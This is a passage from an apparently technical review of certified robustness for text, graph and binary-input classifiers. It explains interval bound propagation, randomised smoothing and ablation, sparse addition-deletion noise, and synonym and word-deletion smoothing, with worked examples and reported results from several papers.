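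Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that a failed attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. Their classifiers read sentences from film reviews character by character, and the attacker could make up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. This gives at most about 1.4 million versions of a sentence, few enough to test them all. A classifier with adversarial training kept 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, but only 25.8% when they tested every version. A classifier trained with interval bounds, a method explained below, kept 73.1% in both tests and had 74.2% accuracy on unaltered sentences.

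Testing every altered version of an input quickly becomes impossible as the attacker's budget grows. For linear models, the top-$k$ sum gives the exact worst case, so these tests are unnecessary, but neural networks need another kind of proof.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that is easier to certify. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input changes the mix of copies only slightly, which limits how much the share of votes for each answer can change.

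*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives this limit for L0 budgets. For binary inputs, the noise flips each entry independently with the same probability, say 0.2. Suppose an app $x$ has a feature that an altered app $x'$ lacks. The feature then appears in 80% of the noisy copies of $x$ and 20% of those of $x'$. The rest of the vector has the same distribution in both.

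Suppose the classifier answers "malware" on 95% of the copies of $x$. The proof uses only this number, so it must hold even for the worst classifier that fits it. That classifier answers "malware" on every copy with the feature, which accounts for 80% of the copies of $x$ but only 20% of the copies of $x'$. The remaining 15% of the copies of $x$ must be ones without the feature. Each of these is four times as likely to come from $x'$ as from $x$, so they account for 60% of the copies of $x'$. The classifier therefore answers "malware" on at least 20% + 60% = 80% of the copies of $x'$, and removing the feature can't change the majority vote.

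With several flips, the possible copies fall into groups $\mathcal{L}_1, \mathcal{L}_2, \dots$ according to the likelihood ratio $\eta_i$, which is how many times as likely a copy in the group is to come from $x$ as from $x'$. The worst classifier fills the groups in descending order of $\eta_i$ until it has used up its vote $p$ on the copies of $x$. If this happens in group $H$, the vote for $x'$ is at least

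$$\sum_{i<H} \Pr(\phi(x') \in \mathcal{L}_i) + \frac{1}{\eta_H}\left(p - \sum_{i<H} \Pr(\phi(x) \in \mathcal{L}_i)\right),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a noisy copy of $x$. The prediction has a certificate if this limit exceeds one half. The result depends only on how many entries differ, not on which ones, so one calculation covers every attack of the same size. With a flip probability of 0.2, the vote must exceed 87.5% to certify one flip, 96.9% for two and 99.2% for three.

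Smoothing for images usually adds Gaussian noise instead. *Position* (2025) gives the Euclidean distance that this certifies as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates of the votes for the top two classes. Since $k$ flips have a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{k}$, the formula also applies to binary inputs, but its limits are weaker. With two classes and a $\sigma$ of 0.59, which would flip about 20% of the entries after rounding, it requires a vote of about 95% for one flip and 99% for two.

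There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Lee and colleagues estimated each vote from 100,000 copies and used a lower limit with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It applies to the voting classifier, not to the network that classifies each copy.

On handwritten digits reduced to black and white, the certified accuracy was 92.1% for one flipped pixel, 77.4% for two and 35.7% for five. Testing every possible flip showed that the actual accuracy was 95.4% for one and 92.6% for two, so accuracy on unaltered digits must have been at least 95.4%. The proof therefore missed about 15% of images that were robust to two flips, because it also has to hold for classifiers that behave far more erratically than the real one.

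Knowing more about the classifier gives tighter limits. Lee and colleagues computed the exact worst case for a decision tree that uses each feature at most once. On molecules described by 1,024 binary features, the worst-case predicted probability differed from the general limit by an average of 0.36 when one feature was flipped and 0.40 when two were.

### Noise that keeps the input sparse

Flipping every entry with the same probability repeats the original problem with dense perturbations. In the toy spam filter, the message contains 100 of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary. A flip probability of only 0.01 adds about 99 false words and removes one real one, so about half the words in a typical copy are false. Even this much noise gives only weak guarantees, because the vote must exceed 99.5% to certify one flip and 99.99% to certify two. A probability of 0.2 would give stronger guarantees,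 but it would add about 1,980 false words.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses separate probabilities for adding an absent feature ($p_+$) and deleting a present one ($p_-$). With $p_+ = 0.0001$ and $p_- = 0.4$, a copy of the message gains about one false word and loses 40 real ones. The copy is much shorter than the original, but nearly all of its words are real.

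They also give the attacker separate budgets for additions and deletions. The likelihood-ratio argument still works, but the two now have very different limits. In the example, the vote must exceed 80% to certify one deletion, 92% for two and 99.5% for five. Under uniform noise of 0.01, a vote of 99.5% was barely enough to certify a single flip.

Additions are much harder to certify with these settings. If a spammer adds a word, 60% of the copies of the altered message contain it, but copies of the original almost never do. The vote on the original therefore gives almost no information about how the classifier treats copies with the added word. Certifying one addition would require the classifier to misclassify fewer than one in 12,000 copies of the original.

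Deleting more words helps because the noise then removes the spammer's additions more often. If the noise never adds words, it removes all $k$ additions with probability $p_-^k$, which must exceed one half for a certificate to exist. With $p_- = 0.8$, a certificate can cover at most three additions.

Bojchevski and colleagues tested this on a citation network of 2,810 papers, using a graph neural network, which classifies each paper from its own words and those of the papers linked to it. The vocabulary has 2,879 words, of which a paper contains about 51. The attacker may change words in any paper, and the budget covers the whole network. The table shows the largest certified budget, averaged over papers:

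| Noise | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Keep a random 20% of entries, hide the rest | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Add with 0.01, delete with 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Add with 0.01, delete with 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Never add, delete with 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Randomised ablation takes a vote over copies of the input, each with a random set of entries hidden. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes it as the state of the art for L0 certificates at the time. Flipping an entry can affect only the copies that keep it, so if each copy keeps 20% of entries, one flip can move the vote by at most 20 percentage points and three flips by at most 49. But each copy of a paper then keeps only about 10 of its 51 words, along with some 566 zeros that carry little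 information.

Adding words with probability 0.01 puts about 28 false words into each paper, more than the 20 real words that remain after deletion at a rate of 0.6. But accuracy on unaltered data varied by at most 2% across the flip probabilities tested. The network can also use linked papers, which may help offset the noise. A spam filter that classifies one message at a time might need a much lower rate of additions.

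Certificates for deletions can also protect against additions. If an attacker has added five words, the original is five deletions away from the version the classifier receives. If the received version is certified against five deletions, the classifier would have given the original the same answer. Bojchevski and colleagues make this argument for graphs, where attackers often find it easier to add links than to remove them. An attacker can still produce an input that has no certificate, but the defender knows which answers to trust.

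Robustness was harder to certify against changes to links than against changes to words, and hardest against added links. A paper has only about six links on average, so a few false ones can outweigh the evidence from real ones. Uniform noise of 0.01 would add about 28 false links per paper. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph models they tested is really robust, especially to changes in links.

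Their method is also much faster. It needs at most $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups of copies for $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions, however long the vector. For large photographs, this cut the time needed to calculate the limits from four days to 2.5 milliseconds. Classifying the copies still takes far longer, because they used up to a million copies per input.

### Boxes around allowed words

Another approach calculates how much a network's output can change, without using random copies. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word in a text at once, each with a word from a fixed list of near-synonyms. The median film review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Interval bound propagation covers them all. It encloses the embeddings of each word's permitted replacements in a box, then calculates the range of values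 that every later part of the network can take.

Suppose an attacker can keep the word "good" or replace it with "fine" or "decent". Their embeddings are (0.6, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5), and the rest of the text is fixed. The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2e_1 - e_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2e_2 - e_1), \quad s = h_1 - h_2 + 0.7,$$

where $(e_1, e_2)$ is the embedding and a positive score $s$ means a positive review. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, take the lowest value of each entry with a positive weight and the highest value of each entry with a negative one. The lowest value of $h_1$ is therefore 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. The ranges are:

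| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| $e_2$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.7 |
| $s$ | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The lower limit on the score is 0.1, which is positive, so no permitted word can change the answer. The actual scores are 1.7 for "good", 1.2 for "fine" and 0.4 for "decent". The limit comes from the corner (0.3, 0.5), which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second of "decent" and isn't the embedding of any permitted word. If the constant were 0.5 instead of 0.7, all three words would still have positive scores, but the lower limit would be −0.1 and there would be no certificate.

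This slack grows from layer to layer, so the method works well only on networks trained for it. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They also train a layer that rearranges the embeddings so the boxes fit more tightly. Without this layer, certified accuracy on their development set never exceeded 52.2%.

On IMDB reviews, their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, and 75.0% under an attack that searched for damaging replacements. The true worst-case accuracy must lie between these two figures, so the certified figure is at most 0.8 percentage points too low. This robustness came with a fall in ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data instead gave 35.2% accuracy under the attack and only 0.3% certified accuracy.

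Each word had at most eight replacements, chosen from nearby words in embeddings that keep opposites apart. A simpler defence would treat all linked synonyms as the same word, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Putting a box around every word overestimates the effect of an attacker who can change only a few. Suppose a text has 50 words, and the best replacement raises a neuron's input by 0.3 for one word and by 0.1 for each of the others. The boxes give an upper bound of 5.2 on the total rise, but three replacements can raise the input by at most 0.5. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply the largest effect of a single replacement by the number of replacements, which gives a bound of 0.9 here. They use boxes only after the first layer. Checking a text takes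 as much computation as two runs of the network, however many replacements are allowed.

They tested networks with few layers and expected the bounds to become looser in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become too loose to use on BERT.

### Random synonyms

Smoothing doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it also works on BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes noisy copies of a text by replacing every word with a random word from its set of related words. If a word and its synonym have nearly the same set, swapping one for the other hardly changes the mix of copies.

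Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of word $i$'s set that it has in common with the set of any permitted synonym. If the attacker can replace every word, the vote for any class changes by at most

$$1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

If two words overlap by 90% and 95% and the rest overlap fully, the limit is 14.5 percentage points. The correct class can fall by this much while its rival rises by the same amount, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 29 points. In a long text, the overlaps have to be nearly complete. If 50 words each overlap by 98%, the limit is 64 points, and no lead is large enough.

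Ye and colleagues avoid most of this loss by building the sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain links no more than $K$ words, they all get the same set, and swapping them has no effect on the vote. For longer chains, each word gets the $K$ linked words with the most similar embeddings. The choice of $K$ affects both kinds of accuracy on IMDB reviews:

| $K$ | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
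|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Small sets overlap too little for a proof, while very large ones replace words with others that have little to do with them.

In the same test, Jia and colleagues' method had a certified accuracy of 79.74%, so smoothing was only slightly better on this kind of network. Smoothing's main advantage was that it could be applied to BERT, which raised certified accuracy to 87.35%. Without smoothing, BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under an attack with synonyms.

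These percentages depend on the synonym list, so they aren't comparable between papers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB, 7.2% above the next-best method in its comparison, but SAFER had a higher figure in its own tests. The later paper also criticises SAFER for linking unrelated words, and reports that SAFER gained some robustness while its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%.

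### Inserted and deleted words

The proofs for synonym lists don't cover inserted or deleted words. A newer kind of smoothing deletes words at random, so texts of different lengths can produce the same noisy copy. For example, deleting "very" from "a very good film" gives "a good film", which is also a possible copy of "a good film" when no words are deleted.

Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability $\psi$, and let $c$ be the largest number of words that the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$ have in common in the same order. If the original vote is $p$, the vote for $x'$ is at least

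$$\psi^{|x'| - |x|}\left(p - 1 + \psi^{|x| - c}\right),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words in $x$. With a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote of 95%, one replaced word can lower the vote to 85% at worst, and five can lower it to 54%. The certificate therefore covers five replacements. It also covers six insertions.

A deletion rate of 0.9 leaves about 50 words of a 500-word review but only one word of a ten-word sentence. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the rate depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because inserting a word also changes the deletion rate. In tests on four language tasks, the method increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Because the number of possible texts grows very quickly with each edit, 30 orders of magnitude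 correspond to only about five more replaced words for a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000.

These certificates cover replacing any word with any other, which makes them stronger than certificates for synonyms but not always more desirable. If a classifier is certified for five edits on a short positive review, it must still output "positive" when those edits make the review negative.

*CluCERT* (2025) stays closer to the original meaning by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to attackers who change both tokens and continuous values. As in the proof by Lee and colleagues, its worst case for common kinds of token noise depends on how many tokens the attacker may change, not which ones, so it doesn't need to search all the altered texts.
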